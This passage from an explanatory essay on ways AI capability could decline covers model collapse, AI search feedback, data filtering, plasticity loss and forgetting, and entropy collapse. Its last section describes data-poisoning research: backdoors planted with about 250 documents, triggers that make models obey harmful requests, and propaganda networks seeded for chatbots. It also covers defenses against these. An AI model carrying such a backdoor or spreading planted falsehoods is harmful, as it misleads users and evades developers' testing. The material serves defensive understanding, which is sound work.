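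Variety between models helps when their mistakes differ. In the copying example from the previous section, a model has a 37% chance of losing an item that appears once in its data. If five models lose items independently, the chance that all five lose a given item is 0.37⁵, or about 0.7%. But if all five trained on a web snapshot that lacked the item, none can supply it.

Models that learn from one another may also lose this variety. Wu, Zhou and Su cite work by Vu and colleagues on a network in which every model learns from all the others. The results suggest that this exchange can improve the models but also makes them behave more alike.

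### AI search that reads AI-written pages

Machine-written pages can affect an AI's answers without entering its training data. If an assistant searches the web and finds pages that contain earlier AI answers, it may repeat those answers.

Graphite simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as Axios reported in June 2026. The firm asked the models for recommendations, such as the best restaurant in San Francisco. It first gave them real pages that commercial AI search tools had found, then turned their answers into articles and supplied these as sources in later rounds. The models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Graphite calls this "AI search collapse".

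Graphite sells advice on how to appear in AI search results, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The work has not been peer reviewed, and its simulation does not show that real AI search is collapsing. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they keep improving their methods. Some agreement between answers is also desirable, since everyone who asks when a shop closes should get the same correct time.

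The model's weights don't change in this case, so the decline is relative to the world. Restoring an older model wouldn't fix it, because that model would search the same web. The search company would have to choose better pages, for instance by favoring first-hand reviews over articles that just repeat a list.

### Languages with little human text

*The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that collapse would affect small languages and marginalized communities first. Their writing is often already rare in training data, and new human text is expensive for them to collect. AI could also add proportionally more text to a small language. If people have published 100 million words in a language and AI adds another 100 million, half the total is machine-written. The same addition to English would be negligible.

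The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2, an old language model, to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were before and after adding machine-generated ones. The languages began to overlap on this measure, and Swedish and Polish changed most. The researchers call the result preliminary. They measured a change in the text, not the performance of a new model trained on it, and Swedish and Polish are not especially small languages. The surveys by Pew and by Dolezal and colleagues don't help here, because both cover only English pages.

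Synthetic text could also help a small language. A model that has learned from many languages can translate textbooks or write exercises that nobody has published in that language. Trinity Large's roughly one trillion tokens of synthetic multilingual text show that this is possible on a large scale, but the 14 languages its developers name, such as Spanish, Hindi and Bengali, all have many millions of speakers. Fluent speakers would need to check the output in a smaller language, because mistakes could make up a noticeable part of everything written in it.

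### How well filtering works

Developers already remove some machine-written text from training data. DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. For a later model, DeepSeek removed poor machine translations and output from weaker models, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It treats such text as a hidden form of duplication because it adds little information.

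An imperfect filter can help a lot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human pages. The developer removes the 99 flagged pages and keeps 901, of which 10 are machine-written. The machine-written share falls from 10% to 1.1%, and under the square rule above, the lasting error falls by a factor of about 80.

Detectors may not always perform this well. When Dolezal and colleagues compared four of them, Pangram's made no errors on passages longer than 50 words, but another became much less accurate when the text was inside a web page's code, and a third detector largely failed on text in languages other than English. Each test of passage length used only 20 AI and 20 human samples. Even a perfect score on so few samples is weak evidence of a low error rate, because a detector with a true error rate of 10% would get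 all 20 samples of one kind right about 12% of the time.

A filter's mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across different kinds of text. Jarvis and colleagues cite the C4 dataset, whose makers removed every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words. This also removed pages on which minority groups used former slurs in a positive sense. An AI detector could similarly mistake an unfamiliar dialect for machine output. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the text in that dialect, the filter would cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

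*SynthSentry* judges whole collections instead of single pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how often rare word sequences occur, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then compares these three numbers, f, with their average values μ in text from before AI writing became common:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

The matrix Σ describes how much the three numbers normally vary and how they vary together, so a high score s means the collection differs from ordinary human text by more than usual. Myakala and colleagues found that a simple cutoff flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, though a better calibration method largely corrected this. They also warn that a developer who removes more text than is contaminated loses good data.

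Other filters keep varied text without trying to identify who wrote it. *No Model Required* (2026) tests one that measures how much new material a text contains relative to what came before it. After six generations of training, models trained on the filtered text used a 30% larger vocabulary and produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences than models trained without the filter. More varied text can still be inaccurate, however.

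Filtering may matter less as computing power grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computation, models trained on unfiltered web text seem to do about as well as those trained on filtered text. But the experiments used web pages from before 2023, which probably contained little AI writing. The finding has not yet been tested on a web where a third or more of new pages are machine-written.

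## Whether a system that keeps learning wears out

Developers usually train a language model, freeze its weights and later replace it with a new model. An AGI might instead learn on the job, as people do, and change its weights every day. Continual learning, which means training the same system further on new material, could keep an AGI up to date even where the web has little clean text about recent events, but it could also gradually damage the system.

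### Hanson and Lemire on ageing software

The economist Robin Hanson argues that systems that adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next. He sees this pattern in brains, software, product design, species and single cells, and he applies it to artificial minds. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by "ems", human minds copied into computers. On the Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that an em would have to retire after about a century of experience, because its mind would be too fragile to compete with younger ones.

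In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, a blog post of July 2015, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed Hanson's claim that updates damage a program and that programmers can therefore change it only so many times before they have to throw it away. This claim is separate from the common problem of old programs that stop working because nobody updates them to fit newer computers. Lemire's main counterexamples are the Apache web server and the Linux operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for one type of personal computer, and after more than two decades of patches it ran much of the internet and formed the basis of Android. Its core had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers.

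Lemire credits modularity for this. When a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may be a few thousand lines long, and a programmer can replace it without touching the rest. Programmers also keep old versions and test their changes. If Hanson were right, Lemire argues, a program's age should be measurable, and heavily updated software such as Linux should age fastest. He believes the opposite happens, and he expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

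Ben Babcock, a reader of Lemire's post, wondered how much of the original Linux and Apache code had survived. He compared a heavily updated AI to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace one plank after another until no original planks are left. Neural networks are harder to renew piece by piece. Training spreads a skill over many weights, so an engineer can't swap one skill for a better version as easily as they could replace a sound driver.

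Hanson replied almost a year later on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Why Does Software Rot?*. He divides a system into content, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The architecture becomes harder to change as people build more content on it. In his view, Lemire's examples lasted because their basic design suited a stable problem. The database program Oracle was a worse match for networks of thousands of servers, so some companies switched to newer products.

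Lemire had used Oracle as an example too, and he and Hanson hardly disagree about the facts. Lemire says Oracle never got worse, while Hanson says its design no longer fitted. If both are right, Oracle declined relative to the world without losing any of its abilities.

Hanson accepts one clear exception to his rule. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he says that if every species lost its ability to adapt, life as a whole would have become less adaptable and eventually died out. Generalist species seem to keep adapting indefinitely, even though each individual animal ages. He suspects that this is hard to achieve and requires large sacrifices, since otherwise individual animals wouldn't age either. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he specifically links rot to specialization.

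The same blog post claims that machine learning systems trained in one area usually have more trouble learning a very different one. Researchers can test this directly, which is harder to do for empires or legal systems.

### Losing old skills

A network that keeps learning can lose old skills as it gains new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because it uses the same weights for many tasks. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) can overwrite weights that a language model needs for general knowledge and reasoning.

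A model with only two weights can show the effect. Suppose any weights with w₁ = 1 solve task A, and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 3 solve task B. Training on A from (0, 0) leads to (1, 0). Training on B then raises both weights equally to (2, 1), and the model no longer solves A. The weights (1, 2) would solve both tasks, so the model had room for both skills. It lost A because nothing in the training on B kept w₁ at 1. If training alternates between A and B, the weights approach (1, 2).

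Developers use the same remedy, called replay, when they mix old training material into the new. *MSSR* (2026) calls replay particularly practical for large language models because the alternatives become more demanding as the model grows. For example, to protect the most important weights, a developer would have to work out how important each of billions of weights is. Replay requires the old data or something like it. As a substitute, some developers have the model write its own practice material before the new training starts, though this brings back some of the risk of training on earlier models' output.

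How much a language model forgets varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that report losses of about 2% to 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. One found that larger models forgot more. Another found that some models got much worse while others barely changed. A third concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes which task the model infers from a request, and that the old ability remains. If so, a developer might recover it with much less training than the model first needed.

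How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, on language tasks and simulated robot tasks. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but substantially weakened old ones, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss elsewhere. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Models forgot more the further their distribution of answers moved from the original. Reinforcement learning probably moves it less because the model starts from answers it already gives.

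*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports an encouraging result for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The models forgot little and kept learning well when researchers trained them on one task after another with reinforcement learning and no special protection against forgetting. This depended on a combination of conditions, including a large pre-trained model to start from. When the researchers removed any one of them, catastrophic forgetting returned.

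### Losing the ability to learn

Even a network that remembers everything can lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, is the best-known demonstration. The team trained a network on a series of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 kinds of object, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses, so about half a million tasks were possible. For each pair, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and the team then tested it on 200 new ones.

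The tasks don't get harder on average, and the team tested the network only on the pair it had just learned, so a fall in accuracy means worse learning, not forgetting. The networks reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and can learn only very simple rules. Dohare's *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, so the network lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

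In another test, a network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the team compared it with a fresh network trained on the same images. Earlier learning helped at first but reduced accuracy after 40 kinds of object, and at 100 the network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

A simulated four-legged robot did even worse when it learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that developers have also used on language models. On ground that never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. So loss of plasticity doesn't require a changing world, at least in reinforcement learning, where the system's own changing behavior alters the data it learns from.

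Inside the worn networks, many units had gone nearly silent, others had become too similar to one another, and the weights had grown. A silent unit contributes little to the answer, so training has little reason to correct it. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units as training goes on. The program keeps a running score for each unit,

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|,

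where h is the unit's current output and Σ|w| adds up the sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit has a low score if it is usually silent or if the next layer ignores it. The program gives such a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset unit can't disturb what the network already does. It also protects the unit from another reset for a while, because its score starts at zero.

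In the test with 100 kinds of object, replacing about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 training steps was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, also preserved learning on the ImageNet pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. Several other popular techniques made the loss of plasticity worse.

These experiments provide the measure of age that Lemire asked for, and by that measure ordinary networks do age, as Hanson predicted. But his expectation that preventing rot would take a lot of resources looks wrong here, since resetting one unit every few hundred steps takes almost no extra computation. Lemire says Linux lasts for a similar reason, because small parts are replaced while the rest keeps working. The networks were small and the tasks simple, so it is unknown whether resetting units would work with so little extra computation on an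 AGI.

### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The models learned from 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French and five other languages, before starting again with English. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle, and measured how quickly its predictions improved. They discarded the copy so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

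At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after more practice with other languages. Eventually every model became slower. The smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The team fitted this formula for the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins in a model with P weights:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269.

Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The following table applies the formula to several sizes. The row for 400 billion weights, the size of Trinity Large, extends the formula far beyond anything the team tested or discussed.

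| Weights | Training before decline begins | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 314 million | 0.7 trillion tokens | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 400 billion | 255 trillion | 640 |

The middle rows have some support. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training. Models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent sign of this after the same amount.

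If the formula holds at frontier scale, a developer who trains a model once is unlikely to reach the limit. The figure in the last row is about seven times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3. An AGI that learned from everything it did would have no set end to its training, and a larger network would only postpone the problem. The losses in the experiment, though, such as taking slightly longer to learn Vietnamese, were too small to make a model useless, and they were sometimes hard to separate from the differing effects of each language.

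The team found no single cause. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly silent. But of the three models the team examined most closely, the smallest lost the most plasticity, and its share of silent units did not rise steadily. Models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so abrupt switches between languages don't explain the loss. The team lists Dohare and colleagues' resets as a possible remedy but did not test them. Another possible remedy is stronger weight decay, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence for, though it somewhat reduces the model's initial performance.

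### The "brain rot" study

A system's training data may matter as much as how long it learns. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four language models that were already trained and trained them further on posts from Twitter/X to test whether trivial text would damage them. The largest was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

They defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on length and engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and reposts in total, while the comparison posts had over 100 tokens and no reactions. The second was based on content. An AI model sorted the posts, and junk meant superficial topics, exaggerated claims and attention-seeking language. After training the models on the posts, they briefly trained every model to follow instructions.

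The table gives Llama 3's scores for different shares of junk. The reasoning test consists of grade-school science questions. In the long-text test, the model must find and combine information in about 4,000 tokens.

| Share of junk | Reasoning (engagement) | Long text (engagement) | Reasoning (content) | Long text (content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
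| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Short, popular posts did the most harm. Answering without first reasoning through the question accounted for more than 70% of the model's failures on the reasoning test. The model also complied with harmful instructions more often.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the version trained entirely on short, popular posts. They trained it further on up to 50,000 examples of following instructions, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, or on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instructions helped more, but the best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original in reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts. The junk had lowered those scores by about 20 and 23 points, so the repair recovered about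 3 points in reasoning and 14 on long texts.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, criticize the damaged model's answers. After six rounds, the damaged model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original did. When it criticized its own answers, it made even more errors than it did without any criticism. The improvement with GPT-4o-mini suggests that some of the damage was a bad habit, but GPT-4o-mini also supplied knowledge and logic, so the test can't show how much ability the damaged model still had.

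One objection is that bad data has always made bad models. Xing and colleagues answer that popularity differs from poor writing, and that nobody had shown it to be harmful. Their design makes this hard to judge, because the popular posts were also the short ones. When they varied one property at a time, popularity alone lowered reasoning scores by 16.6 points and length alone lowered them by 10. Length had the larger effect on long texts. Popularity therefore does seem to have an effect, at least in Llama 3.

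The content labels are less reliable, since the AI model matched human judges on only 76% of posts. The study also covered only one social network and four fairly small models. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

The first two rows of the table show that training on long, unpopular posts without any junk lowered the model's reasoning score by 5 points. Part of the damage therefore came from training a finished model on nothing but tweets, with no replay of its earlier material. The junk was only about 1.2 million tokens, roughly a twelve-millionth of Llama 3's original training data, so the result looks more like forgetting than like wear from long use. A developer who mixed in plenty of good text would probably see much less damage. With 20% junk, the score was less than one point lower than with no junk.

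Further training didn't undo the damage, but Meta's original Llama 3 still exists, and loading it recovers the lost 20 points.

### Narrowing during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it can make a model's answers more alike. Researchers measure the variety of answers by their entropy,

H = −Σ p·log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible answer. If a model uses four methods equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it uses one method 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A sharp fall of this kind is called entropy collapse.

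The cause is a feedback loop. The training program raises the probability of attempts that did better than average. The model then produces those attempts more often, so they get rewarded more often, and methods it rarely tries have few chances to be rewarded.

This can leave the model's usual score intact or even improve it, because the favored method works on familiar problems. But the model does worse on problems that only another method can solve. If it tries that method 25% of the time, it has a 90% chance of using it at least once in eight attempts. If it tries it 1% of the time, the chance is 8%. Rare methods disappear much as rare data does in model collapse, although here the training data may be sound.

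*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with lower entropy give less varied answers and that their confidence is less well calibrated. It attributes the loss of entropy mainly to training on the tokens in better-than-average attempts. Its remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, adjusts how much those tokens count during training, which controlled entropy and improved performance.

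Simpler remedies have worked less well. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, but according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) this only postpones the fall in entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that concentrating training on the most uncertain tokens often fails too. As late as October 2026, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggested that entropy collapse may be one of the central obstacles to doing more post-training.

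A model trained once usually plateaus. *R^3* (2026) describes entropy falling early in training and performance leveling off too soon. A system that kept learning by reinforcement for years would be at greater risk of decline, because it might need a method it had stopped trying long before.

### What going back would cost

Restoring an earlier copy of a system that learns in use erases what it learned recently along with the damage. If the operator saves a copy every day but takes 90 days to notice that something has gone wrong, restoring a copy from before the problem erases about 90 days of learning. Saving a copy every hour would hardly help, since most of the loss comes from the delay in noticing.

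Loss of plasticity is harder to undo by restoring an earlier copy than damage from a bad batch of data. After a bad batch, the operator can return to the copy saved the day before. Plasticity fades gradually, so there is no last good copy. The older the copy, the more easily it learns but the less it knows. If it then relearns the same material by the same method, it will lose plasticity again.

The operator can avoid most of this by saving the experience as well as the weights. After a bad batch, the operator can restore the earlier copy and retrain it on the recorded material, leaving out whatever did the damage. If the network has lost plasticity more generally, the operator can discard it and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues report that developers usually do this already when they have substantial new data.

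Periodically retraining a system from scratch avoids wear but costs money. Suppose a system collects the same amount of new data each year, and its operator retrains it from scratch every year. Over ten years, the operator has to process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 years' worth of that data, while a system that learned continually would process 10. Each retraining also has to process the original training text again. For a large language model, this costs at least millions of dollars each time, but a company that could afford to build an AGI could probably afford to retrain it.

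Training a new network on past experience only works if somebody recorded that experience and is allowed to keep it. For example, a hospital might let an AGI learn from its patients but forbid it to store their files. The system's weights would then be the only record of what it had learned, and the operator would have no data for training a new network.

A separate memory avoids some of these problems by leaving the weights unchanged. The model writes new information into a database and looks it up when needed, and the operator can delete a false entry without losing the rest. In Hanson's terms, this turns new knowledge into content that people can change without touching the architecture. A database suits facts better than skills. It can record that a client has moved, but what a system learns from thousands of attempts at a delicate repair is hard to write down. Coding assistants already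 face a version of this limit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues hope that continual learning would let these assistants adapt to an unfamiliar software project without relying entirely on long prompts.

Even if every learning system wore out, replacements could preserve general capability. Hanson himself expects fresh copies of young minds to replace worn-out ems, and the economy he imagines keeps growing. Each new copy would have to learn its job again, so society would lose some experience with each replacement, as it does when people retire. General capability would decline only if systems wore out faster than their owners could train new ones.

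There is little evidence yet on how years of continual learning affect large systems. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a method for preserving both old skills and plasticity in models with more than a billion weights, but Cho and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on only eight tasks. Dohare and colleagues warn that a network may show no loss over a small number of tasks and still deteriorate severely over many.

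## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to damage or steer the model trained on it. Most of the bad training data in the previous sections was there by accident or because researchers were testing its effects. Developers collect text from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can try to poison a model without breaking into a company's computers. A poisoner can also choose material that filters miss and ordinary tests don't reveal.

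### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner would have to control some percentage of a model's training data. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, even a tiny percentage is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger ones trained on more text. The rest, with 600 million or 2 billion weights, got half or double that number of tokens per weight.

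The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. A hidden fault that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work reliably on any model with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others.

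Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. The team found a similar pattern when fine-tuning a Llama model. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model would obey harmful requests after a trigger, with either 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

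The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. These results show a narrow fault rather than a general loss of ability. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models, and that earlier research found that more complex faults, such as writing insecure code, were harder to plant.

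### Why a constant number matters

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a model with 600 million weights, at 20 tokens per weight. The table shows what an attacker would need if that percentage had to stay the same, and what they would need if only the number of documents mattered.

| Training data | Documents needed at 0.0035% | Documents needed if the number is constant |
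|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion (largest in the experiment) | 5,400 | 250 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 750,000 | 250 |

Training on more text would protect a model if the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned pages, but if it takes a constant number, more text can help the attacker. To get 250 pages into a model's training data, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 if the developer collects 1% of planted pages, but only 2,500 if the developer collects 10%. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, since Qwen3's dataset is about 140 times larger than any in the experiment.

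Anthropic argues that getting a chosen document into the training data at all has always been harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this step with text that outsiders add to other people's websites. About 72% of the planted texts survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived an openly available set of filters, so about 4% would have reached the training data. But the filters removed ordinary user comments almost as often, which means they were mostly rejecting poor pages rather than detecting poison. An automated campaign could make up for the losses by planting more text.

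Graf and colleagues also trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pre-training, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favored company in about 72% of test pairs, compared with 53% for a clean model. Post-training on clean examples reduced this 19-point gap to less than 3 points, but reduced a similar gap in the smallest model only to about 7 points. Some planted faults may therefore largely disappear before release. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

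### Propaganda written for chatbots

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a French government agency exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to fill training data than to reach human readers.

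Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they report that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that the network has been this successful. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in answers to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame gaps in reliable coverage more than manipulation. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.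 Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can look for such gaps and fill them.

Later audits cover a wider range of false news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports rates of 18% for August 2024 and 35% for August 2025, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports more than 28% for January 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three quarters of the time in July 2026. The audits used different claims and chatbots, so their results are hard to compare.

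None of these audits separates the effect of training data from that of web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who made up a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the story. That is much too soon for a developer to have trained and released a new model, so although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching the web.

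*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) comes closest to measuring an effect of training data on released models. The researchers further trained a 13-billion-weight Llama model on 6,400 documents from media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Human judges also found that commercial chatbots described China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English in 75% of comparisons. This second result is a correlation, and state media mostly address human readers, so it doesn't prove deliberate poisoning. It also concerns the models' opinions, not their capability.

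Blocking crawlers may have increased this influence. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched English web collections for state media, defined to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump occurred mainly because independent outlets blocked crawlers. All state media made up only 0.19% of all pages in 2025.

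Newer campaigns may be larger. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes thousands of fake websites and Wikipedia clones from the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency. It also claims that the campaign influences AI answers, but such an entry is weak evidence for that.

### Poisoning as protection or protest

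Many artists object to companies training image models on their work without permission, and tools such as Nightshade let them poison a picture by altering it slightly before they post it. People see little difference, but a model trained on enough of these pictures can learn wrong associations. Outsiders can rarely tell whether poisoning has affected a released model, because most developers don't disclose which images they used.

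*Train in Vain* (2026) tests a similar method that lets owners of computer code protect it while keeping the programs working. When researchers poisoned only 1% of a dataset and fine-tuned a code model with about a billion weights on it, the model ended up about as good as before. The owner would have prevented an improvement without taking away any existing ability. This laboratory test didn't measure harm to a commercial product.

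Other people want to damage AI models in general. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted material. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody had previously measured the output of such tools in use, so there has been little evidence for claims about their success.

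A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers within about seven months, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated a planted story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This error also looks like an effect of web search rather than training. According to TechRadar, however, planting falsehoods worsens the errors that AI's critics complain about.

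### Defenses and their costs

Anthropic argues that developers have some advantage over poisoners, because a poisoner has to choose the material first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Each way of using this advantage has a drawback.

Provenance records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it, so the developer can remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. But trustworthy websites also carry text submitted by strangers. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering user-submitted text separately and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. A developer could discard all user-submitted text, but would then lose discussions like those on Stack Overflow.

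Filters catch nonsense more easily than plausible falsehoods. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, as developers do to produce synthetic data, the rewriting removed the nonsense but kept about two thirds of the false claims. Filtering by source avoids checking each claim, but someone has to decide which sources to exclude. *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding the Pravda network and other sites under European Union sanctions. In small languages, such exclusions can remove a lot of text. According to Li and colleagues, government-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in one large training dataset.

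A dataset that a developer stored years ago can't contain pages planted last month, but it also lacks recent information. It protects against later tampering only if the developer stored the text itself. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an attacker could buy expired addresses and change what appears there.

Testing before release works well only if the tests make the fault appear. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Researchers are therefore working on ways to detect backdoors without trying every phrase.

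Further training on clean data can weaken a fault that nobody has found. Souly and colleagues saw this with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. This defense takes computing power, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that it worked.

### Why hidden faults make rollback harder

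To roll back a poisoned model, a developer has to know which earlier copy is clean. The developer can't tell from ordinary test scores if clean and poisoned models perform equally well without the trigger.

Suppose somebody plants a backdoor in web text in 2027, and a developer trains a new model every year on its growing collection of text. If nobody discovers the backdoor until 2030, the models from 2027 to 2030 may all contain it. Going back to the 2026 model would erase four years of progress. Removing the poisoned documents and retraining would preserve most of that progress, but the developer would have to find the documents first. If it can't, it may not know that the 2026 model is the last one without the backdoor.

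Models can also pass on what they learned from poisoned data by writing training material for later models. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish would probably not spread this way, because the model writes normally unless the trigger appears in its input. But a false belief could spread, and the new text would have no obvious connection to the poisoned data.

### General ability and trust

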